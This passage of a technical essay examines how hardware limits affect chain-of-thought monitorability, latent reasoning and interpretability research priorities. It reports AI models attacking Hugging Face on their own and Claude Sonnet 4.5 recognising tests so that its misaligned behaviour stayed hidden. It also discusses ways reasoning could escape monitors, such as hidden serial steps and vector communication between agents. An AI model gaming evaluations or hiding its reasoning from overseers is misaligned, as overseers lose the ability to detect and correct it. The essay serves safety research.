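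This kind of sparsity saves little on a GPU. The layer must compute all 8,192 activations before it can select the eight to keep. That takes about 2.1 million multiplications per token, four times as many as the feed-forward layer of the dense model with the same loss. A mixture-of-experts router, by contrast, selects experts before the chip reads any of their weights.

Weight sparsity suits the hardware even less. Suppose a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has scattered non-zero weights that make up one in a thousand of its entries. If the software stores the full matrix, 99.9% of the reading and multiplying is wasted. If it stores only the non-zero weights, it must also store their positions. At two bytes for each weight and two for its column, the chip does half as much arithmetic per byte as it would with a dense 16-bit matrix. The work also moves from the matrix units, which need solid blocks,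 to general-purpose circuits about 15 times slower on an H100. An expert in a mixture-of-experts model, by contrast, is a solid block of weights, so the chip can load and multiply it at full speed.

The two kinds of sparsity could be combined. Korznikov and colleagues found that cutting the active neurons from 64 to 8 requires a layer only about 2.3 times as wide to keep the same loss. They suggest that mixture of experts, which widens layers without a proportional increase in arithmetic, could make such wide layers practical in larger language models, but they have not trained such a model.

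## Do hardware limits push reasoning out of readable text?

Interpretability tools take time to adapt to each new design, so safety researchers also rely on simpler evidence, the text a model writes while it works on a problem. Most strong models now write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Latent reasoning, which some researchers call "neuralese", would instead carry those steps in the model's internal vectors, where nobody can easily read them. Hardware gives companies a reason to adopt it, because a vector holds far more than a token, but so far a stronger reason to stay with text, because passing vectors from one step to the next prevents chips from training on a whole passage at once. No company has confirmed that a deployed model reasons this way, although OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reportedly runs some of its layers more than once for each token it writes.

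### What the written steps show

In Raschka's example, a model looks for two numbers whose sum is 10 and whose product is 21. It tries 5 and 5, gets a product of 25, and moves on to 3 and 7. A reader sees the failed attempt as well as the answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue that reading such steps lets people look for signs that a model intends to misbehave. OpenAI considers this potentially far more effective than watching only a model's actions and final answers.

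It has already been useful in practice. OpenAI caught misaligned behaviour this way while training a model in 2025, as Hashim (2026) recounts in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*. In July 2026 several OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, said that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways to reconstruct what had happened, according to Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*

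The reasoning text is still an incomplete record. Korbak and colleagues accept that some misbehaviour goes unnoticed, and Raschka notes that the text is not guaranteed to reflect accurately what happens inside the model.

A transformer can't do very long calculations without writing tokens along the way. Attention lets a layer read what the layers below it computed for earlier tokens, so information moves to later tokens and higher layers. Only the chosen token goes back to the bottom layer. Suppose each layer performs one step of a calculation in which every step needs the previous result. A model with 93 layers, the number in Kimi K3, can do 93 steps per pass. A calculation of 1,000 steps then takes at least 11 passes, with ten tokens written in between.

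Opaque serial depth, a measure of this limit defined by Google DeepMind researchers, is roughly the longest chain of dependent steps that a model can run without producing anything readable. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has proposed a specific way to calculate it. A model with a low opaque serial depth has to pass long calculations through its text, though the text need not explain them.

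Current models can do a modest amount of work without writing out their reasoning. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, on 43 benchmarks. Without a chain of thought, models such as GPT-5.5 answer half of the questions that take people about three minutes. That time has doubled roughly every year, and if it kept doubling at that rate, it would reach an hour in a little over four years.

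### Seventeen bits per token

The efficiency argument for latent reasoning starts with how little a token can carry. If a model has a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, choosing one conveys at most:

log₂(131,072) = 17 bits

The vector from which the model chose that token may have 7,000 numbers of 16 bits each:

7,000 × 16 = 112,000 bits

The vector has room for about 6,600 times as much information as a token. The real gap could be wider, because most tokens are partly predictable. The perplexity of 5.65 that Moonshot's small hybrid reached on held-out text corresponds to only 2.5 bits per token. The gap could also be much narrower, because the numbers in a vector overlap in what they represent, and later tokens can already read much of the vector's content through attention. The ratio therefore measures capacity and is little guide to how much better a model would reason with the vector.

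Text is also slow to produce. On the example chip that needs 7 milliseconds to read a 70-billion-weight model, a single user waits 70 seconds for 10,000 tokens of reasoning. A latent step reads the same weights and adds the same amount to the KV cache as a text token, so it saves time only if it replaces several tokens. If one latent step replaced ten tokens, the wait would fall to 7 seconds.

Speculative decoding already gets more text from each read of the model's weights, though, and it doesn't combine with latent steps. The main model can't check a whole draft in one pass if each input includes the final vector from the previous step, because that vector doesn't exist yet. DeepSeek's drafting system averaged more than five tokens per pass on maths and code with a small Qwen model, so for a single user a latent step would have to replace more than five tokens to match it. Diffusion models,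 which write about 20 tokens per pass, also relieve the bottleneck while keeping the output in text.

### Why parallel training protects text

Passing vectors forward would bring back the sequential training that limited early recurrent networks. The input at position 101 would include the output from position 100, so the chip would have to compute position 100 first.

On the example chip, the arithmetic for a 4,000-token passage takes 0.56 seconds in parallel. Processing the tokens in sequence takes 28 seconds, 50 times as long, because the chip has to read all the weights 4,000 times. Engineers could fill the idle time by training on 50 passages together. But DeepSeek-V3 would need about 9,600 passages, or 38 million tokens, to use its experts fully, and the chips would have to store the intermediate results for all those passages until the backward pass. The correction signal would also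 have to travel back through thousands of steps, where it can fade or explode.

This penalty also gives safety researchers a kind of guarantee. Parallel chips can't shorten a chain of steps that depend on each other, so any design that trains quickly in parallel must have short hidden chains.

The guarantee covers the hybrid models already released. Kimi K3 passes a recurrent state from token to token, but it still writes its reasoning as ordinary tokens. A chip can merge the linear state updates in parallel, so over a million tokens the hidden chain within a layer is closer to twenty steps long than a million. Tasks whose steps can be merged in the same way are a partial exception. For example, a suitable recurrent layer could track shuffled objects through hundreds of moves without writing any of them down. Nobody can read the recurrent state directly, but the same is true of an ordinary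 KV cache.

### What reinforcement learning changes

Reinforcement learning weakens this protection because the model already writes its practice attempts one token at a time. Passing a vector along as well would add little time to writing the attempts but much more to learning from them, which a text-based model can do in parallel.

The INTELLECT-2 project gives a basis for a rough estimate. Writing the attempts took four times as much computation as learning from them, so writing accounted for 80% of the total and learning for 20%. If the learning also ran in sequence, its forward pass would take about as long as the writing and its backward pass about twice as long:

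0.8 + 3 × 0.8 = 3.2 times the present cost

The next table applies this figure and the 50-fold penalty for sequential pretraining to three ways of dividing a training budget. Values are relative to an ordinary model, which is 1 in every row.

| Share of the budget spent on pretraining | Vectors passed forward throughout | Vectors passed forward only in reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45 | 1.2 |
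| 50% | 27 | 2.1 |
| 10% | 7.9 | 3.0 |

The 50-fold penalty is a worst case, since larger batches would reduce it. Even so, the middle column suggests that a growing share of reinforcement learning won't by itself make fully recurrent training attractive. A staged approach, in which a company pretrains in parallel and adds the vectors afterwards, is more likely to displace text. By this estimate, the second stage would break even if each latent step replaced a little over three tokens, and the company would then save on every answer it served. However, it's uncertain whether adding the vectors that late would work.

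One argument that reasoning in vectors would work is that it could make it easier to find which steps led to success, a problem called credit assignment. A token is a discrete choice, so the correction signal can't flow back through it. Training on text therefore usually relies on whether the whole attempt succeeded, and a success makes all its tokens more likely, including useless ones. With vectors, the signal can reach each earlier step and show how it should change. However, simple rules that give more credit to the important tokens might recover some of that advantage for text, and on long chains the signal through vectors may be too faint or unstable to help.

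Reasoning in text is probably easier to learn at first than reasoning in vectors, because pretraining data contains a huge number of worked solutions written by people and no examples of good reasoning in vectors. Choosing a token also removes small numerical errors that a vector would pass on to the next step. Some researchers expect vectors to be easier, because it should be easier to train weights to carry out a procedure directly than to write tokens that together carry it out. No large-scale experiment has settled this.

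Tools and people also need text. An agent has to write search queries, code and messages. Notes in plain language also remain usable when a company replaces the model or lets a different one continue the work. These needs would keep text where a model communicates with something else, but not in its private reasoning between tool calls.

### Experiments with latent reasoning

The best-known early attempt is Coconut, short for Chain of Continuous Thought, which researchers at Meta published in late 2024. It feeds the model's last internal vector back in as the next input, without converting it to a word. According to Nexairi's *What Is Neuralese and Why Should You Care?*, Coconut beat written reasoning on logic tasks, apparently because a vector can keep several possible paths open at once. Written reasoning still did better on school maths, and the experiments used GPT-2, with 124 million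 weights, so they are weak evidence about large models.

Raschka describes a newer experiment, the Full-bandwidth transformer from August 2026, which keeps the tokens and uses a learned gate to combine each newly written one with the final vector from the previous position. With a base model of 1 billion weights, it wrote shorter reasoning on a set of maths problems and was at least as accurate. The shortening disappeared once the researchers had trained the model to follow instructions, and they didn't check whether adding layers would have shortened the reasoning just as much.

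Looped models do all their extra computation within one token, so they do something more limited than latent reasoning, although the two are sometimes grouped together. Huginn, a looped model from 2025 with 3.5 billion weights, was trained on 800 billion tokens with a varying number of loops. Its scores on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, levelled off after about eight loops, while its maths and coding scores kept improving with more loops. Huginn can still write a chain of thought.

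Later looped models use fewer passes. Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open-weight model from July 2026, runs its 22 layers twice. Its developers found that further passes brought small gains but slowed training and made it less stable. They also tried sharing one KV cache between the two passes, which halved the cache but made the model worse, so the released version keeps a separate cache for each pass.

The most careful estimate of the benefit of looping comes from *SMELT*, a September 2026 study that Raschka summarises. *SMELT* ran the middle half of a mixture-of-experts model twice, then narrowed the model's vectors and added experts so that arithmetic per token, total weights and cache size stayed about the same as in an ordinary model. Based on models of up to 54 billion weights, it estimates that the looped version needs 6.8 to 18% less training computation to reach the same loss. This saving gives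 companies a moderate reason to use looping.

### What is known about Astra

In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI had used such a technique, also called recurrent depth, in GPT-6 Astra. The report relied on an anonymous source with knowledge of the model's development. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of computation in the company's frontier models was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Hashim notes that Pachocki didn't deny the use of recurrence.

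Raschka thinks Astra probably does use loops, but notes that a model with twice as many ordinary layers would also fit Pachocki's statement. Either way, doubling the depth from 93 to 186 steps per pass would only halve the tokens needed for the earlier 1,000-step calculation, from ten to five. A model that passed vectors from token to token without limit would need none. If Pachocki's figure is right, and counts the whole computation between one written token and the next, Astra isn't a latent reasoner in that sense. Outsiders can't check the figure because OpenAI hasn't published the architecture.

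The largest open-weight models are easier to judge because their layouts are public. The published layouts of Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash have no path that returns a token's final vector to the bottom of the network, and both models reason in tokens.

Astra's written reasoning is nevertheless less useful to monitors than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Architecture may not be the main cause. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak attributed the decline to the models' growing intelligence. Raschka makes a similar point by comparing Sol with the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna, which uses 80% more tokens for similar performance. Few people would call Sol uninterpretable because it writes less. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes, so it has fewer to write about.

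Korbak and Pachocki, who were both at OpenAI when they made these comments, also helped write a broader study that partly supports what they said. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines how much models can do without writing and how well they can control what they write. It finds that lower perplexity in the base model and some architecture changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought, and that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase control over the chain of thought. The researchers call both measures imperfect proxies, but expect models to become harder to monitor as they scale. draganover's forum post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2026) also finds a strong correlation between a base model's perplexity and what the finished model can do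 without writing.

The effect of hardware limits on written reasoning is therefore probably mostly indirect. Mixture of experts and more efficient attention let a company train a better text predictor for the same money, and a better predictor needs to write out less of its reasoning. Looping has a similar effect. None of these requires a company to give up text, but together they leave more of the reasoning unwritten.

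### Proposals to keep reasoning readable

Korbak and colleagues ask developers to consider how each design decision affects monitoring. The *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI companies, proposes norms for doing so. Developers would run standard tests of how clear and faithful a model's reasoning is, publish the scores, and prefer not to train the reasoning to "look nice". Without that training, the reasoning may embarrass companies or offend users. OpenAI partly avoids this by hiding most of the text from users, which also prevents outsiders from monitoring it.

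A proposal published a week after Astra's release deals with architecture directly. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies for:

- independently verified reports of opaque serial depth for every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including internal prototypes
- regular evidence, perhaps every six months, on how monitorability varies with architecture and training, which outside experts could check with their own experiments
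- a public policy on which designs would allow much more latent reasoning, what tests would clear them, and how the company weighs performance against monitoring

The verifiers could interview employees without seeing the designs, provided that employees also had a way to report false claims. Companies could state depth as a multiple of an open-weight model's depth. This would still reveal some intellectual property, but Redwood Research argues that the public interest justifies the disclosure.

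Depth is an incomplete measure, as the proposal acknowledges. Agents that shared parts of their KV caches could communicate in vectors with only a small increase in depth. Two models of equal depth can also differ greatly in how much they get done per pass, so the proposal suggests tracking performance without written reasoning, either alongside depth or instead of it.

A stricter option is for companies to refuse recurrent depth altogether. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said the reported technique crossed one of the industry's few red lines. Several of the experts Kahn spoke to were less worried about Astra than about the precedent, since competitors might copy the method and extend it until nothing readable remained. By *SMELT*'s estimate, a company that refused would need 7 to 22% more training computation to match a rival's looped model. That is manageable for one generation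 of models, but hard to sustain alone if rivals keep finding similar savings. Companies would give up much less today by refusing to pass vectors between tokens, because nobody has shown that this technique helps a large model.

OpenAI's commitment is less specific. In its report on Astra, the company promises not to accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit", but Gizmodo found no explanation of how it would define that limit. A limit on architecture alone would also not cover the gains that come from better text prediction. draganover therefore asks all the leading companies to publish how their models' perplexity relates to the length of task the models can complete without writing. OpenAI has already done so. Anthropic has published its perplexity scores and would only have to add the task lengths.

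## Which systems should alignment and interpretability research study?

Research groups can't rebuild their tools for every new design, so they have to choose which systems to study. Some study the models that companies deploy now, some look for methods that would work on any system, and others prepare for designs that may come next or try to influence what companies build. Memory limits affect this choice because they help determine both which designs prevail and which models researchers have the hardware to inspect internally.

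### What researchers can load

*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus et al., 2024) examined 184 interpretability papers and recorded the largest open-weight model each one studied. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on the MMLU exam, where guessing scores 25%. Llama 3.1 405B, the leading open model at the time, scored above 80%.

The gap has narrowed since that count. Neuronpedia, a public library of interpretability tools, now lists sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5, GPT-OSS and the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.3, so it covers some mixture-of-experts and hybrid models. But Llama 3.3 is only a fortieth the size of Kimi K3. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports tests on models of 25 million to 8 billion weights, because its researchers had no access to the internals of frontier models. They expect their findings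 to hold for larger models because the results were consistent across the sizes tested. Such extrapolation can fail. For example, the single dominant stream found in small models with hyper-connections did not appear in DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

Memory explains much of the preference for small models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues put the practical limit for a well-equipped lab at about 70 billion weights, since a model with 530 billion takes 1 TB at 16 bits per weight and must be split across several machines. Kimi K3 needs 1.4 TB even at 4 bits per weight. Its model page lists a compatible Dell server with Nvidia B300 GPUs, eight of which hold roughly 2 TB. *The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) calls such clusters prohibitively expensive for individual researchers and small laboratories.

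Studying K3's activations takes memory and storage beyond what loading the model requires. Each activation vector has 7,168 numbers, or about 14 KB at 16 bits per number, so recording one layer's vectors for a billion tokens takes 14 TB, and recording all 93 layers takes 1.3 petabytes. An SAE with 100,000 dictionary entries would add 1.4 billion weights for each layer it covers.

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), funded by the US National Science Foundation, tries to spread these costs. Northeastern University developed it with a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. A researcher writes an experiment on a laptop, and the software converts it into a graph of operations and sends it to a server that already has the model loaded. The server inserts those operations between the model's own steps and returns only the numbers the researcher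 asked to keep. Many users share one copy of the model, and its large internal vectors don't have to be sent over the internet. In one of Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' examples, three added lines of code set three neurons in Llama 3.1 8B to a high value, and the model then completed "The truth is the" with "lie" instead of "truth".

The service is free for researchers, according to NDIF's *Get Started* page, and *eDIF* (2025) describes a European counterpart. But the largest language model featured in NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* is Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from 2024. Shared servers also can't help with closed models, because their developers don't release the weights.

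A cheaper option is to study a small model with a similar layout, such as Kimi Linear. It has three recurrent layers for every full-attention layer, as K3 does, and its 48 billion weights fit on one H100 at one byte per weight. But it lacks K3's attention residuals, so a tool that works on it might fail on K3.

### Study the models in use

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, then gave up the goal of fully reverse-engineering models. Its paper *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* proposes choosing a practical task on a capable current model, trying the simplest method first, and judging every method by whether it helps with the task. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that 30 to 60 full-time researchers work this way.

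The team's main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests but had become much better at recognising tests. When the researchers subtracted a steering vector for test awareness, derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better, despite years of work on them. A small model that couldn't recognise a test would not have revealed this problem. The intervention may itself have caused some of the 8%, and Google DeepMind calls ruling out such side effects a core difficulty.

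This approach may tie research to a design that companies are about to abandon. It also favours projects with visible benefits. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. Google DeepMind's team replies to the general worry that it wants work that will be useful within about ten years, and that it takes seriously the chance that AI will match people in all areas in two to five years.

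### Find methods that fit any design

A method that assumes nothing about layers or attention would still apply after a change of architecture, so its users wouldn't need to forecast one. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is doing theoretical research to find such methods. It wants to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe, and to train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. Sampling alone can't provide that estimate for rare failures, because a tester would need about three billion answers to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in a billion.

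ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that, for any architecture and any desired precision, some method of analysing the network's structure can estimate its average output as accurately as sampling does, with a similar amount of computation. The average-case version covers typical networks with random weights, which are very different from a trained model that might change its behaviour when it matters.

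Today's general methods tend to be coarse. Behavioural tests work on anything that produces output, but Sonnet 4.5 passed them by recognising that it was being tested. Barez and colleagues describe a similar trade-off inside models, where probes are fairly robust and need little computation but reveal little detail, while tracing a circuit can take more computation than is practical for a frontier model. Shared software such as *nnterp* (2025) saves researchers programming work by giving them one interface to many transformer variants, but it doesn't help them interpret a recurrent state.

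### Prepare for the next design

Steven Byrnes expects a bigger change than new kinds of layers. *Foom & Doom 2* predicts "brain-like" AI that learns by reinforcement instead of by imitating human text. Byrnes argues that today's models mostly behave well because pretraining makes them produce what people would write in the same situation. A system without that imitation would learn how people behave without wanting to behave the same way. Nobody knows how long it would take to write a reward function that instils that desire, so Byrnes wants the work to begin before such systems exist.

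Google DeepMind's team is sceptical of long-term projects without clear milestones. It usually recommends waiting for better test systems when the available ones are poor. There are no brain-like AI systems to test, and research aimed at the wrong design may be wasted. Recurrent layers are much easier to study because anyone can download a model that has them.

We can also infer little about Byrnes's scenario from hardware limits. *Foom & Doom 1* describes a small team reaching superintelligence with very little computing power. If that happened, the need to reduce memory traffic in large data centres would not have determined the design.

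### Influence what companies build

Korbak and colleagues ask developers to consider whether a model's reasoning will be readable when they choose an architecture, and Redwood Research wants companies to report how much hidden computation their designs allow. Preventing a design from spreading, especially before companies have built software and chips around it, may be far easier than inventing tools for it afterwards.

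Other researchers want to build models that are interpretable from the start. Google DeepMind's team saw no sign that such techniques would become efficient enough for frontier models. More recently, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) compared ordinary and interpretable models trained over a thousandfold range of computation, and found that all four of its measures of interpretability improved with scale. It then extrapolated to Steerling, an interpretable model with 8 billion weights trained on 1.35 trillion tokens, and predicted its loss to within 0.11 nats. That is an error of up to 12% in perplexity, which is larger than the difference between many rival architectures. Steerling is also small, with one 350th as many weights as K3.

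Competition is the harder problem, because when one company gives up a saving, its rivals can still keep theirs. Influence therefore works best where companies have little to give up, as with passing vectors between tokens.

### Does the architecture matter much?

The argument so far might give hardware too much weight. If a model's behaviour comes mainly from its training data and rewards, researchers could study those and treat the network's architecture as a detail. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland et al., 2025) argues that understanding how structure in the data shapes structure in the trained model is central to alignment.

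Byrnes illustrates the power of pretraining with a made-up example. A model might write a correct proof with probability 10⁻⁵⁰ before any training, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after learning from feedback and 30% after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Pretraining would then supply 47 of the 49.5 factors of ten of improvement. Byrnes adds that this could change if reinforcement learning keeps growing.

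Evidence on internal representations partly supports the same position. According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Chen and colleagues take as their starting point, models with different architectures and data come to agree, as they grow, on which inputs resemble each other. Researchers often measure this with centred kernel alignment (CKA). They run the same inputs through two models, put each model's vectors in the rows of a matrix, X or Y, and subtract the average of each column:

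CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² ÷ (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

The bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries. A score of 1 means the two models arrange the inputs identically, apart from rotation and scale.

Similar representations don't guarantee similar computation, however. Chen and colleagues cite work by Usama and Chang, who compared models as they solved problems. The similarity of their representations, measured by CKA, was 0.875 before the models committed to an answer and 0.274 afterwards. Agreement was slightly higher on problems that the models collectively failed (0.897) than on those they solved (0.830). In Chen and colleagues' own tests, representations grew more alike with scale, yet recall still depended on whether a model could look back at the text. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point out that two networks can do equally well on the same training set, compute their answers differently,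 and then generalise differently.

The position is therefore stronger for some kinds of research than others. Whether a model flatters or deceives people probably depends much more on its training than on its attention layers. But detecting deception inside the model requires knowing where the model stores the relevant information, which the architecture determines. Hardware also influences training. Reinforcement learning is easy to spread over scattered machines, which makes it cheaper to do more of the training that Byrnes worries about.

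### Three questions about a candidate

For any design, a research group can ask how likely hardware pressure makes it to prevail, how much current methods lose on it, and how long new methods would take to build. Multiplying the first two answers gives a rough ranking:

expected loss = chance that the design prevails × share of current methods' value lost

The third answer determines when to start. Work should begin now if the tools would take longer to build than the design would take to become common.

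One candidate is a sparse-attention MoE model, a type that DeepSeek and MiniMax already offer and that reduces memory traffic on the chips most companies use. Barez and colleagues explain that activation patching is harder to interpret in MoE models because replacing one internal vector can change which experts later layers select, so the output mixes the direct effect with the effect of rerouting. A second run that forces later layers to keep their original experts could separate the two effects. If the patch lowers an answer's log-probability by 2.0 with free routing and by 0.5 with fixed routing, rerouting accounts for the other 1.5. K3 can also choose about 10³⁴ sets of experts in each layer, which greatly enlarges the search for a circuit.

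Experts have some advantages for researchers. Most of the machine-written descriptions that Herbst and colleagues collected predicted an expert's activity with an F1 score above 0.8 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). Scores were higher in models that use a smaller share of their experts. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) notes that many methods for dense models are hard to adapt to MoE models, but cites work that steered models reliably by switching off individual experts. These tools took time to appear. Mixtral popularised open-weight MoE models in December 2023, while *RouterInterp*, a method for explaining how routers choose experts, came out in October 2026. Sparse attention has had even less study.

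Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.5 combine recurrent layers with attention, but MiniMax abandoned its own hybrid, so this design's future is less certain. Probes and steering vectors mostly carry over, and adapting existing tools can be quick. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) applied SAEs and steering to a model that combines a mixture of experts with attention and Gated DeltaNet layers, about six months after Alibaba first released a large model of that kind. Its steering vectors for five behavioural traits mainly changed one thing, the model's tendency to act on its own. Reading the recurrent state is harder, and the method built for it failed on a model with 4 billion weights.

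A latent-reasoning model would pass vectors between tokens instead of writing out its reasoning. No company has confirmed deploying one, and this design would slow pretraining badly. Researchers could still probe and steer the vectors, but they would lose the written reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) used GPT-4o to classify the claims of 1,000 recent papers on written reasoning and found that 21.7% relied on it for interpretability or safety. The paper also argues that written reasoning often misrepresents how a model reached its answer, so some of the confidence researchers would lose is unwarranted.

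The figures in the table are judgements based on these findings, not measurements. A design "prevails" if most leading open-weight models use it at the end of 2028. The chances can add up to more than 100% because one model can combine several designs.

| | Sparse-attention MoE | Recurrent hybrid | Latent reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that it prevails | 80% | 40% | 10% |
| Value of current methods lost | 30% | 40% | 80% |
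| Expected loss | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Time to build new methods | 1–2 years | 2–3 years | 3 years or more |

Based on these numbers, most of the adaptation work should go to sparse-attention MoE models, where companies already use designs that the tools don't fully cover. Recurrent states come next. Latent reasoning would tie for first if its chance of prevailing reached 30%, and a convincing large-scale result could quickly raise it that far. Because its tools would take the longest to build, it makes sense to start a small effort on small models early, while also trying to persuade companies not to adopt latent reasoning, which would take fewer resources.

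The ranking depends on a group's methods. Researchers who study only behaviour lose almost nothing when mixture-of-experts or recurrent layers replace older parts, so they would do better to choose models by how companies trained them.
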